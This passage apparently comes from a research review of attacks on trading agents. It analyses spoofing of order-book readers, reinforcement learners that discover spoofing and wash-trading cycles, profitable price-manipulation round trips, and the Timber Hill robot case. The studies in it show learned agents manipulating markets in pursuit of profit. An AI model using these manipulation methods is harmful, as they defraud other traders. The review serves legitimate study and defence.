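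A reinforcement learning agent is harder to copy with a substitute model than a price predictor, because the attacker has to imitate its actions, not just its forecasts. Faghan and colleagues suggest imitating the victim from its recorded behaviour, as Wu and colleagues did with simulated robots, but they did not try this on a trading agent. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), this approach worked on a learned traffic-light controller, whose signals anyone on the road can see.

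If the attacker also designs the orders in a simulated market, the simulator is a second substitute, and the attack may exploit its flaws instead of the victim's. Coletta and colleagues demonstrated such a flaw in their neural simulator, which set the price of each new sell order relative to the current best ask. An agent could lower the best ask with a single order, and the simulated sellers would then lower their prices, pushing the market down. The researchers stress that this is a weakness of the simulator, not how a real market behaves.

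## Spoofing traders that read the order book

If a trader treats large bids as a sign that the price will rise, an attacker may be able to mislead it with a large false bid, without training an adversary or building a substitute model. Researchers have studied this kind of attack mostly on traders much simpler than deep reinforcement learning agents.

### Why traders read the book

Orders reveal some of what other traders know, so a trader with a poor estimate of an asset's value can improve it by watching what others offer to pay. The trader can also learn which prices others are likely to accept.

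Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market to study when spoofing is profitable. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended the work in a longer article with the same main title. The market has 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each arrives at random times, receives a noisy reading of the asset's fundamental value, and places an order for one share. "Zero-intelligence" traders set their price at a random distance from their estimate of that value and learn nothing from the order book. "Belief learners" also use recent orders to estimate which prices will be accepted.

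The researchers let traders choose among seven zero-intelligence strategies, which ignore the order book, and four belief-learning strategies, which read it. They then searched for equilibria, in which no trader would gain by switching strategies. Belief learners were present in most of the markets without a spoofer. They were most common when there were many traders, the fundamental value changed slowly and each trader's own information was poor. Every trader ignored the book when there were 28 traders, large changes in value and fairly good private information.

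### How a false bid changes a trader's price

A belief learner that wants to buy estimates the chance that a bid at price P will fill as

f(P) = F / (F + R),

where F counts past bids that filled at P or below, plus asks at P or below, and R counts rejected bids at P or above. If a lower bid filled, a bid at P probably would have too. If a higher bid failed, a bid at P probably would have failed as well. The trader then picks the price that maximises its expected gain, (v − P) × f(P), where v is what it thinks the share is worth.

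Suppose the share is worth $100.10 to the trader, which is considering two prices. A spoofer then displays bids for ten shares at $100.00, and these go unfilled for long enough to count as ten rejections:

| | Bid $100.00 | Bid $100.02 |
|---|---|---|
| F | 8 | 9 |
| R, honest book | 2 | 1 |
| Expected gain, honest book | 10¢ × 80% = 8.0¢ | 8¢ × 90% = 7.2¢ |
| R, with false bids | 12 | 1 |
| Expected gain, with false bids | 10¢ × 40% = 4.0¢ | 8¢ × 90% = 7.2¢ |

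The trader raises its bid from $100.00 to $100.02, although nothing about the share has changed. Other belief learners see the higher bid and may raise their own. A spoofer that already owns shares can sell at the higher price and cancel the false bids.

### What spoofing did to traders and prices

Wang and Wellman ran 20,000 pairs of simulations for each equilibrium that included belief learners. The two simulations in each pair differed only in whether a spoofer was present. The spoofer raised prices in every market. It also made prices less accurate, with trades taking place significantly further from the best available estimate of the fundamental value.

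The effect was larger with 28 traders than with 65. The distortion tended to grow during the session when most traders were belief learners, because they kept confirming one another's mistake. Zero-intelligence traders partly corrected the distortion when they were in the majority.

In the smaller markets, spoofing reduced the belief learners' combined gains from trade by 184 on average and raised those of the zero-intelligence traders by 19. Total gains were around 18,000, so the harm was about 1%. The test also favoured the spoofer, whose false bid was for 200 shares in a book that normally held about 12 on each side. The spoofer could always cancel the bid before anyone traded with it. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in highly liquid markets, where trading is easier.

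The spoofed traders here are simple learners that update a count of accepted and rejected orders, without a neural network or reward-based training. The experiment shows that learning from genuine orders can make traders vulnerable to spoof orders, but it can't show how much spoofing would change the behavior of a deep policy.

### Who paid in Byrd's market

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested spoofing on traders that do not learn. The market contained 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders and 10 fast traders that follow a fixed rule based on order-book imbalance. Byrd added a scripted spoofer that bought shares, placed false bids, waited for the price to rise, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids. The test covered 1,160 simulated market days. On 200 of them, the same trader ran in an "honest" mode that left out the false bids.

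The imbalance readers lost money to spoofing, and larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit. The zero-intelligence and value traders gained. The following are average daily profits per trader, with the honest figures taken from a later run of the same market:

| | With an honest trader | With the scripted spoofer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest trader or spoofer | $517 | $88,985 |
| Imbalance reader closest to the exchange | $1,985 | −$15,494 |
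| Each other imbalance reader | −$1,654 | −$267,769 |
| Each value trader | −$30 | $1,011 |
| Each zero-intelligence trader | $55 | $3,661 |

Multiplying each row by its number of traders and adding the results gives a total close to zero, as expected when traders only pass money to one another. The ten imbalance readers together lost about $2.4 million a day. The spoofer received less than 4% of this, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 bystanders.

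The bystanders probably gained because the false bids led the imbalance readers to buy from them at inflated prices and later sell at lower ones. Byrd suggests instead that the readers had been exploiting the bystanders and no longer could. That can't be the main reason, since nine of the ten readers were already losing money in the honest market. In that market, reading the order book was profitable only for the trader with the fastest connection.

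The victims follow a fixed rule, so their losses are weak evidence of how a trained policy would fare. A neural network may use imbalance together with many other features and respond to it only in some conditions, and it may also have learned to ignore imbalance when it is unreliable.

### A learner that discovers spoofing

Byrd then replaced the scripted spoofer with a program that had to learn to make money. It used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. Each situation was a combination of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the program owned shares and whether it had unfilled orders. The program could buy immediately, place a bid below the current price, refresh or cancel its bids, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

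A restricted version that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing earned $405 a day after ten days of training. The full version earned between $23,644 and $120,997, depending on how large a bid Byrd allowed, and most of its profit came from the imbalance readers. A separate program that scored behaviour from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing) gave the learner an average of 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a fixed spoofing policy and 0 for an honest one. The learner also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when other traders filled its bids.

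The learner discovered this strategy without a reward for deceiving anyone, but the design helped. Before training it, Byrd confirmed that a fixed rule could spoof profitably with the same conditions and actions. The learner had to find a good sequence within that small set, which is much easier than working one out from raw order-book data.

### Penalising spoof-like behaviour

The scoring program was a neural network. Byrd collected 2.6 million sequences of 20 order actions, about 3% of them from the scripted spoofer, then used 64% of the sequences to train the network and the rest to validate and test it. Byrd used its score, Θ, in two ways. The first reduces the reward for a profitable sale:

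r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

If the learner makes $1,000 after a sequence that scores 0.9, it receives a reward of only $100. Before the learner trades, the second method scores the recent history that each possible action would produce, and makes the learner less likely to choose actions that would look like spoofing.

| Learner | Average score | Its daily profit | Daily result of each slower imbalance reader |
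|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Full, no penalty | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Full, reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Full, adjusted choice of action | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The last column casts doubt on Byrd's conclusion that the penalised learners stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The slower imbalance readers still lost nearly 50 times as much to the penalised learners as to the restricted learner, and the penalised learners earned about 50 times as much as the restricted one. The penalised learners may have spoofed occasionally, or harmed the readers in a way the scoring program did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour that the program recognises. A firm using such a penalty would therefore need to measure other traders' losses as well as the score.

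### Manipulation with and without a ready-made action

The earlier study *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) gave its trader manipulative actions in advance. The trader moves around a small grid on which each square stands for a level of portfolio growth. A blocked square represents a shortage of people to trade with, and a manipulative action moves the block aside. When manipulation carried the same penalty as an honest move, it was among the best actions in most squares. When its penalty was raised to about four and a half times that of an honest move, to represent a fine, it was no longer worthwhile in any square. Reducing its success rate to one half, or to one in ten, still left it worthwhile in some squares.

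This model has no victim, because the researchers assumed that the market would respond. It shows how a fine can change the best plan when manipulation works, but offers no evidence that manipulation would work on a learned policy. In *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) also let their trader spoof and found that it did so less as the fine increased.

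*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) removes the ready-made spoofing action. Its trader is a market maker whose objective penalizes large inventories. The trader observes its own inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral, and can place small or large limit orders, trade at the market price, or wait. It can therefore spoof only through a sequence of actions, such as placing a large bid and then a sell order.

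The sequence can be profitable because sell orders fill faster when the book is buy-heavy. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) reports Nasdaq data from April 2023 in which an order to sell Cisco shares at the best ask had a 10% chance of filling within five seconds in a neutral book and an 18% chance in a buy-heavy one. For Microsoft, the chance rose only from 58% to 63%.

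Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is optimal for some market makers if sell orders are more likely to fill than buy orders in a buy-heavy book, and buy orders are more likely to fill than sell orders in a sell-heavy one. The proof also assumes that each side's fill chances rise and fall with imbalance in the usual way. Under these conditions, any algorithm that finds the best strategy will spoof if the market maker's tolerance for inventory risk falls within a certain range. All the stocks they examined had such a range. A market maker that is very averse to holding inventory will just sell, while a more tolerant one will accept the risk that its large bid fills.

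García Arenas later reserved the word "spoofing" for cases where the market maker would prefer the large bid not to fill. Sometimes it would prefer the bid to fill, because it could then quickly resell the shares in the buy-heavy book. He calls the wider category, which covers both cases, quote-based manipulation.

This work represents the victim as a set of fill rates estimated from ordinary trading. The buy-heavy books in that data were mostly buy-heavy for honest reasons, and other traders might respond less to a book that one market maker keeps tilting. The proof also concerns algorithms that reach the best strategy, which a deep network trained on limited data may not do. The work is therefore stronger evidence that a learning agent could have a reason to manipulate the market than that any particular agent would be deceived.

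*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2022) used deep reinforcement learning to train only the manipulator. Its target was a benchmark, a reference price that is calculated from trades and determines what other contracts pay. The manipulator held a position tied to the benchmark and accepted worse results in the market to gain more on that position. The other traders were zero-intelligence traders, which do not learn from the book. The study therefore shows that a deep policy can learn to move a price, but not that other traders can deceive such a policy.

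### Would a deep policy react in the same way?

A deep policy that learned to buy when large bids appear would probably be vulnerable, because a false bid can look identical to an honest one. Trading firms use such signals. García Arenas cites a survey by the Dutch financial regulator in which trading algorithms used between 100 and 1,000 features, with imbalance among the most important.

A policy that takes imbalance as an input may give more weight to recent trades, or act on imbalance only when it has lasted for some time, so it won't necessarily buy whenever bids outweigh asks. An experimenter could test this for a particular agent by running Byrd's scripted spoofer against it in ABIDES, with and without masking the false orders.

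### What it costs to ignore the book

The simplest protection is to ignore displayed orders, but traders then lose whatever honest orders reveal. Wang and colleagues' results allow a comparison between this loss and the loss from being spoofed. The figures below show the traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible, in markets where the fundamental value changed slowly. A range, or two figures, means that the researchers found more than one equilibrium.

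| Market | Reading allowed, no spoofer | Reading allowed, spoofer present | Nobody reads the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders, good private information | 99.0–99.2% | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| 28 traders, poor private information | 99.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| 65 traders, good private information | 98.8–99.2% | 98.5–98.8% | 93.7% or 98.6% |
| 65 traders, poor private information | 98.7% | 98.9–99.0% | 99.2–99.5% |

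In the first market, spoofing cost the traders less than one percentage point, while ignoring the book cost them about seven. In the last market, the traders did better as a group when nobody read the book. Even so, 70% to 87% of traders in these four markets kept reading it with a spoofer present, because none could do better by switching alone.

Ignoring part of the order book can work better than ignoring all of it. Wang and colleagues tested belief learners that skipped the price level just behind the best price, where their spoofer placed its false bids. In a market with 64 traders, slow changes in value and poor private information, a spoofer reduced total gains from about 42,100 to 41,700 when everyone used the standard method. When everyone skipped the spoofed level, gains stayed at about 42,100 despite the spoofer. Skipping it did little harm because the most useful information was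 at the best bid and ask.

The researchers also tried having the exchange hide the best one or two price levels from everyone. This reduced spoofing and left traders better off when the fundamental value was fairly stable. When that value changed quickly, traders lost more from the missing information than they had from spoofing.

The designer of a deep trading agent faces the same choice when selecting its inputs. An agent that sees only the best bid and ask can't react directly to a false order behind them, but it may miss useful warnings of price moves. The designer could train one version on the full book and another on part of it, then run both with and without a spoofer to measure how much the extra levels help or hurt. Even an agent that sees no displayed orders is still somewhat exposed, because traders who do see them help set the prices it trades at.

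## When attacking a trading agent pays

An attack pays when the attacker gains more from its trades or other holdings than it loses to fees, price impact and unwanted positions. Byrd's scripted spoofer made money in simulation, while Ataiefard and Hemmati's adversary lost money against every victim. The outcome depends on how prices respond to orders and how much the victim's reaction adds to that response.

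### Profitable round trips

*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) defines a price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. The trader has no forecast of the price and knows only how trades move it. The trader normally loses money, because buying raises the price it pays and selling lowers the price it receives. It profits only if its purchases raise the price by more than its sales lower it.

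Whether that can happen depends on permanent impact, the part of a price change that remains after the trade. Temporary impact affects only the price of the trade itself. Suppose that buying 100 shares raises the price by one cent for good, and that each trade takes place halfway between the old price and the new one. A trader buys 100 shares four times and then sells all 400 at once:

| | Linear impact | Square-root impact |
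|---|---|---|
| Price rise from the four purchases | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| Average purchase price, relative to the start | +2 cents | +2 cents |
| Price fall from the sale | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| Average sale price, relative to the start | +2 cents | +3 cents |
| Profit | $0 | $4 |

Under square-root impact, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far, so the trader gains by buying in several small orders and selling in one large one. If impact instead grew faster than order size, the trader would gain by buying in one large order and selling in several small ones.

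Huberman and Stanzl proved that when the market's response stays the same over time, only linear permanent impact rules out profitable round trips. Temporary impact does not have to be linear. In the linear case, no round trip is profitable if a trade's immediate effect on its own price is at least half its permanent effect.

Even when price impact is linear, a trader can profit from manipulating the price if later trades move it less. In one of their examples, the price starts at $10, each share bought in the first two rounds raises it by $1, and trades in the third round don't affect it. A trader who buys two shares at $12 and two more at $14, then sells all four at $14, makes $4.

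In each of these examples, the trader profits from a formula for how prices respond, and the formula does not include the victim who loses the money.

### A learner that trades against a price formula

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, by Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, tests whether a learning agent can find profitable round trips without knowing the formula. If the agent trades v units at step t, with negative v for a sale, the market price S moves according to

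S_t = S_{t−1} + θ·sign(v)·|v|^δ + σξ,

and the agent trades at the price S_{t−1} + κv. Here θ and δ set the size and shape of the permanent impact, κ sets the temporary cost, σ is the volatility and ξ is random noise. The agent has 21 steps and must finish with no holding. Its expected profit is

−Σ f(v_t)·(v_{t+1} + … + v_21) − κ·Σ v_t²,

where f is the permanent impact and the first sum covers the first 20 steps. That sum multiplies each price move by everything the agent has yet to trade. After a purchase, the remaining trades add up to a sale, so a price rise counts as a gain. The second sum is the temporary cost.

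With the study's values of θ = 0.0001, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.0003, compare two plans that buy equal amounts in the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last:

| | Buy 0.05 each time, then sell 1 | Buy 1 each time, then sell 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Price rise per purchase | 0.000074 | 0.0001 |
| Total rise before the sale | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| Gain from permanent impact | 0.0008 | 0.021 |
| Temporary cost | 0.0003 | 0.126 |
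| Expected profit | +0.0005 | −0.105 |

The second plan exceeds the study's limit of 15 units per step, but it shows how profit depends on trade size. If the agent buys q units each time, the gain is 0.021·q^1.1 and the cost is 0.126·q². The cost grows much faster, so an attacker can't keep raising the profit by trading more. The profit peaks when q is about 0.07 and disappears when q is about 0.14. Spreading out the sale does help. By the study's formula for plans with one buying speed and one selling speed, the best plan buys for 18 steps and sells over the last three, for an expected profit of about 0.0010.

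The learner used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method in which the actor outputs an amount to trade instead of a probability for each action. Its only inputs were its holding, the step number and the price, and it trained for 500 episodes. The model-based alternative was given the correct form of the equations but had to estimate θ, δ and κ from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders. It then calculated the best plan from those estimates.

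Tsaknaki and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new simulations, and also tested two plans calculated from the true values. These are the average profits per round trip, in units of 0.0001, with an asterisk where a single plan's profit was significantly above zero at the 5% level:

| Method | High volatility (0.0168) | Middle (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner, 500 episodes | 11 | 5* | 5* |
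| Model-based, 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Model-based, 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Best plan with two speeds, true values | 32 | 14 | 13* |
| Numerical optimiser, true values | 48 | 25 | 23* |

The learner beat the model-based method whenever both had 500 examples. At middle volatility it also beat the model-based version with 5,000 orders, but at low volatility that version earned more than twice as much as the learner. The model-based figures are averages over 100 repeats, each with new estimates. At middle volatility, the 5,000-order version made a significant profit or loss in only 5% of repeats, about what chance would produce.

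Bad estimates of κ can be very expensive. With 500 orders at high volatility, the standard error of the estimate was nearly six times the true value of κ. A trader who greatly underestimates κ will trade far too much. Trading 15 units in each of 20 steps incurs a temporary cost of 1.35, which is hundreds of times what the best plan in the table earned. Such overtrading probably explains the model-based method's huge average losses.

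An attacker in a volatile market could trade for a long time without knowing whether its strategy worked. Volatility makes the profit of a given plan harder to detect, though it does not change the expected profit, because the noise averages out. Given how much the learner's results varied, a true profit of 0.0005 would take about 400 round trips to reach two standard errors at low volatility, 950 at middle volatility and 30,000 at high volatility.

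The learner settled on buying in each of the first 20 steps, after which the rules forced it to sell. Its results varied about as much as those of the plan that buys 0.05 units each time, so it was probably trading on a similar scale. But the reward complicates the claim that it discovered manipulation. The printed formula is

r = S·v − κv²,

which makes a purchase a gain, although a purchase costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that this form favours buying, and the learner sold first when they reversed the sign of S·v. An agent that receives a reward for buying and then has to sell everything will pump up the price and dump its holding whether or not it has learned that this is profitable. The tests show that the resulting strategy made money, but not that the pursuit of profit led the agent to it. They also report one result for the learner at each volatility, so the table does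 not show how much its success varied between training runs.

The profit also depends on an unusually strong curve in the impact formula. With δ at 0.1, buying 0.05 units moves the price 74% as far as buying 1 unit. If δ were 0.5, with the other values unchanged, the best plan with two speeds would earn about 0.00006, one-eighteenth of what it earns at 0.1. The model also leaves out fixed fees, and a fee of 0.00003 per trade would turn the small plan in the example into a loss.

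Its permanent impact also never fades, but in the data that Nigmatulin and colleagues describe, about half the impact of a large order eventually disappears. A market can follow the square-root rule for large orders without offering profitable round trips if the impact fades in a suitable way.

### Manipulation cycles with and without a herd

A simulation that includes other traders seems closer to an attack. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) put one learning institution among 20,000 small traders, most of whom were more likely to buy when the price had risen over the past five days. The institution started with enough money to buy a quarter of the available shares. An evolutionary search, which tries many variations of a small neural network and builds on the best ones, trained the institution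 to maximise its return over 2,000 trading days.

The institution learned to repeat a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days, then pushed up the price for 38 days, partly by wash trading (trading with itself). It sold over the next 130 days and waited for 28 more. Over 20 simulations of 2,000 trading days, its return averaged 37.7%, or roughly 4% a year, and was always positive. Simple rules did worse. Following recent trends lost 3.9%, and buying without ever selling lost 33.4%, because the model pulls the price back towards a fixed value.

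Wash trading was not essential. When Zhou and colleagues removed its effect on the price, the trained institution earned 39.7%, slightly more than the 36.7% it earned in the comparison run. The cycles also occurred without daily price limits.

To find out what sustained the cycles, the researchers reduced the market to two equations, one for the price and one for the institution's holding. Square-root impact produced sustained cycles once the institution had enough capital, but linear impact did not. Institutions trained with less capital than the equations required for a sustained cycle still made money, so "necessary" in the title refers to sustaining cycles and does not mean that manipulation can be profitable only under square-root impact.

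The cycles also persisted in these equations with the herd removed. Prices swung by 2.17% without herding and 2.27% with it. Even with herding, the small traders' demand was less than 1% of the institution's, so they could hardly have driven the cycle. When the researchers retrained the institution at five strengths of herding, its return in one simulated market was 36% at the weakest, 57% at the second weakest and 41% at the strongest. If the institution had mainly been exploiting the herd, stronger herding should have raised its return more consistently.

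The cycles alone are therefore not evidence that the institution exploited a victim. A direct test would compare the institution's profit and the small traders' losses with and without the small traders' tendency to follow the price.

### When the victim's reaction provides the profit

In *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints*, Nicolai and Risteska (2025) isolate the effect of a victim by starting from a market in which no round trip is profitable and adding a trader whose orders follow mechanically from recent prices. The added trader can make a round trip profitable even though the underlying price response has not changed.

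In their simplest example there are two dates, and the price on each depends only on the net order at that date. The attacker buys q shares at the first date. The price rise makes the victim buy kq shares at the second date, when the attacker sells. If each share bought raises the price by η, the attacker's profit is

η·(k − 2)·q².

The attack pays only if k, the ratio of the victim's order to the attacker's, is greater than 2. Suppose an order for 100 shares temporarily moves the price by one cent, and the attacker buys 100 shares, then sells them while the victim is buying. If the victim buys 300, the net order is 200 and the attacker makes $1. If the victim buys only 100, the two orders cancel out and the attacker loses $1.

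An attacker can earn little from a victim with a small, fixed order size. The agent in the ABIDES-Gym environment buys or sells 100 shares at a time. In this model the attacker does best by buying 25 shares, a quarter of that amount, and earns 12.5 cents before fees. If the provocation works only half the time, the best expected profit falls to about three cents. But the profit grows with the square of the victim's order, so a victim that buys 10,000 shares would yield $1,250 if the price response stayed linear. On this reasoning, small experimental agents are hardly worth attacking for profit, but a large fund or a group of agents that react alike might be.

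Nicolai and Risteska apply the idea to funds that reduce their shareholdings when recent price swings grow. An attacker can raise measured volatility without a large holding by briefly pushing the price up and back down, then trade against the sales that follow. For a fund sector trading one asset, they calculate that the funds' combined holding must be below about 0.165 days of normal trading volume for the market to be safe from this manipulation in all the conditions they tested. When the combined holding equaled one day's volume, manipulation was possible in 66.8% of those conditions. It was easiest in calm markets, where a small disturbance has the largest proportional effect on measured volatility.

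Unlike these funds, a trained policy has no published rule, but an attacker can sometimes work out how it behaves by watching it. *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), a Norwegian Supreme Court judgment, concerns two day traders who independently found a weakness that let them manipulate the prices of a share-trading robot belonging to the American broker Timber Hill. According to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders convicted of breaking algo and manipulating prices*, a court had earlier given them suspended prison sentences and fines roughly equal to what they had made. The Supreme Court cleared them by three votes to two, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*.

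In this case, people made money from an automated trader's reactions by placing orders, without access to its code. But the weakness came from how someone had programmed the robot, so a learned policy may not be as easy to predict or as profitable to exploit.

### Anticipating a predictable trader

An attacker who knows that a trade is coming does not need to provoke it. The attacker's profit may still leave the other trader better or worse off. Take a fund that has to sell 1,000 shares on the fifth of five dates, in a market where a net order of 100 shares moves the price by one cent. An attacker sells 100 shares on each of the first four dates and later buys back 400:

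| | Attacker's profit | Fund's cost from price impact |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | None | $100 |
| Impact disappears after each date; attacker buys back as the fund sells | $20 | $60 |
| Impact is permanent; attacker buys back as the fund sells | $30 | $100 |
| Impact is permanent; attacker buys back 100 at a time afterwards | $36 | $140 |

When price impact disappears quickly, the attacker's early sales don't harm the fund, and the attacker's purchase absorbs part of the fund's order. Nicolai and Risteska show that this plan is the most profitable one when impact is purely temporary. When impact is permanent, the early sales lower the price before the fund arrives, and an attacker who waits to buy back makes more money and raises the fund's cost by 40%.

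Jafree and colleagues gave their learned market maker this kind of advance knowledge. In the main test, the program with the large order traded about one share a second, or about 150 shares in all, roughly 5% of market volume. They measured the market maker's performance by the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the variability of returns) and the program's cost by slippage (the gap between the price it achieved and the price when it started).

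| | Program buying | Program selling |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio before the program started | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio while it traded | 150.4 | −5.0 |
| Program's slippage without the market maker | 7.05 basis points | 10.36 basis points |
| Program's slippage with the market maker | 0.24 basis points | 2.31 basis points |

The market maker profited from the buying program but not from the selling one, although it knew the direction in both cases. It tended to own shares whether the program was buying or selling, so rising prices helped it and falling prices hurt it. More training did not solve this. Its typical holding became the same in both cases, and the researchers tested an earlier version of the agent. The results also come from a fairly small sample of 20 test episodes on each side.

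The program's costs were lower with the market maker in both cases, and lowest when the market maker did best. Jafree and colleagues suggest that the market maker may have steadied the price or supplied orders for the program to trade with, as in the second row of the fund example. But they could not directly compare an informed market maker with an uninformed one under the same conditions. The program also traded about 300 shares in the run without the market maker, twice as many as with it, which would by itself raise its costs. The lower costs may therefore come partly from the smaller order or from having any market maker at all, and a market maker that knew about the program could still have made trading more expensive than an uninformed one would have.

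Predictable traders can also hurt those who fail to anticipate them. An earlier version of the market maker, which had not trained against the program, had a Sharpe ratio of 129 without it and between −92 and −96 when the program traded more than the rest of the market combined. A market maker therefore has an ordinary reason to learn to recognise large orders, even if it does not exploit them.

### Reasons to attack at a loss

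Ataiefard and Hemmati counted an attack as successful if the attacker lost a smaller share than its victim, reasoning that a larger loss would usually make the attack too expensive. An attacker can meet this test and still lose money, so to profit it would need a gain from outside its own trades.

An attacker can recover the cost by holding a position elsewhere. Suppose a trader owns a contract whose value follows the price of a million shares. Each one-cent rise earns the trader $10,000, so losing $5,000 to raise the price by a cent would be worthwhile. Because the contract pays for the price move and not for the victim's loss, the attacker would choose the victim whose reaction moves the price most cheaply. This could be a very different attack from one meant to do the most damage.

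Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman trained an agent to manipulate a benchmark, and their experiments support this motive. Nicolai and Risteska also cite research on traders who move a reference price because other contracts depend on it. Neither the experiments nor this research shows a trader recovering the cost of misleading a deep reinforcement learning agent, but this way of profiting from a moved price is well established.

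Removing a competitor is harder to justify. If an attack costs $10,000 a day and takes 20 days to drive out a rival, the attacker spends $200,000. If reduced competition then earns the attacker an extra $1,000 a day, it would need 200 trading days to break even, assuming that nobody replaces the rival and that the rival doesn't simply switch off or retrain its agent. Ataiefard and Hemmati give harm to a competitor as a motive, but their experiment shows only the victim's losses and doesn't test whether the victim would leave the market or whether the attacker would earn more afterwards.

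An attacker might instead want a rival to trade less aggressively. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies collusion and punishment among learned agents that each have a large order to complete. One agent can worsen another's prices by trading faster, and all of them can reduce their costs by slowing down together. The attacker could therefore recover a temporary loss if the rival learned to trade more slowly. A frozen policy doesn't learn, so this motive applies only if the victim keeps training or its owner changes its behaviour after losses.

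## What an attacker would face in a real market

The adversary in Ataiefard and Hemmati's experiment could identify its victim's orders, saw every decision the victim made, trained against an unchanging copy of the victim, and acted just as fast. An outsider on a real exchange has few of these advantages. Yet two Norwegian day traders exploited Timber Hill's robot using only ordinary orders, and the records of their case show how they did it.

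### The Timber Hill robot

The robot was a market maker in three thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. According to Norway's supreme court, the robot usually kept a bid and an ask in the book all day and moved both automatically after each trade. The move did not depend on how many shares were traded or whether the trade used up the robot's order.

Suppose the robot bids 99 kroner and asks 101, and moves both by one krone after each trade. The traders' method then works like this:

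| Trade | Price | Robot's bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 101 | 100 and 102 |
| Buy 10 | 102 | 101 and 103 |
| Buy 10 | 103 | 102 and 104 |
| Buy 10 | 104 | 103 and 105 |
| Buy 10 | 105 | 104 and 106 |
| Sell all 1,040 | 104 | 103 and 105 |

The purchases cost 105,140 kroner and the sale brings in 108,160, for a profit of 3,020. If the robot bids for only 520 shares at a time, the second half sells at 103 and the profit falls to 2,500. Buying 10 shares moves the price as far as buying 1,000, which is an extreme case of the curved price impact that makes round trips profitable. The traders also sold first and bought back at a lower price.

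Prosecutors charged one trader with 42 instances between November 2007 and March 2008 and the other with 30. Before brokerage fees, the first made 243,000 kroner and the second 156,442, a little over 5,000 kroner per instance. Their combined gains were worth roughly $75,000 at the time, though they occasionally lost money.

### Finding the victim's orders

ABIDES attaches a trader's identity to every order. Ataiefard and Hemmati justify giving their adversary the victim's actions by saying that these are public on many trading platforms. That is true of some markets, but not of the large American stock exchanges:

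| Market | What other traders can learn about who is trading |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Usually nothing; each displayed order has a reference number |
| Toronto Stock Exchange | The broker's number, unless the broker hides it |
| Oslo, in the Timber Hill case | The broker that handled a trade |
| Exchanges that run on Ethereum | The address of the account that traded |

Nasdaq's reference numbers let anyone follow a displayed order until it trades or its owner cancels it, but the owner's next order gets a new number. The data is otherwise very detailed. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) used a licensed record of Nasdaq orders at every price level, with times in nanoseconds. A broker's number is a weak clue to who placed an order, since one broker may serve thousands of clients, and on Ethereum one owner can use many addresses.

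Each completed trade came with confirmation that Timber Hill was on the other side, and the Norwegian traders began pushing the price only after receiving it.

An attacker without such confirmation could try to recognise the victim by its habits, such as a fixed order size or a fixed interval between trades. The attacker could also run small tests. Suppose unrelated traders send a market order to buy 100 shares in 5% of all seconds, and the victim sends one within a second of a large new bid 60% of the time. The attacker would see such an order within a second of 62% of its test bids. After ten tests, the attacker could usually tell that something in the market reacts to large bids, but not whose program it is.

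Anonymity makes it harder to hurt a particular competitor, the motive that Ataiefard and Hemmati propose, than to make an ordinary profit. An attacker who wants to hurt a competitor needs to know which trader is reacting. One who only wants a profit may not care, because a predictable reaction is equally useful whoever makes it.

### Seeing decisions in time

An attacker who can identify the victim's trades still can't see much of its behaviour. The victim places no order when it decides to hold, so the attacker can't tell whether it is holding or switched off. The victim may also trade on other exchanges or privately through a broker. If the attacker estimates the victim's holdings by adding up its trades, the estimate will be wrong from the first missed trade onward.

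In the simulation, the adversary received the victim's action and the profit from it before choosing its own order. On an exchange, an outsider can see an action only once it has produced an order or a trade, and the profit depends on later prices. An adversary that learned to rely on this information would get it late or not at all. The attacker could train the adversary with missing and delayed inputs, but nobody knows how much of the 2023 result would remain.

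Both agents in the experiment also read the order book every 20 milliseconds and could place orders at the same moment. If an attacker's market data and orders took 30 milliseconds in total to travel, the victim would already have made another decision by the time the attacker's response to the previous one arrived. To keep up, the attacker would need computers close to the exchange, as professional high-speed firms have.

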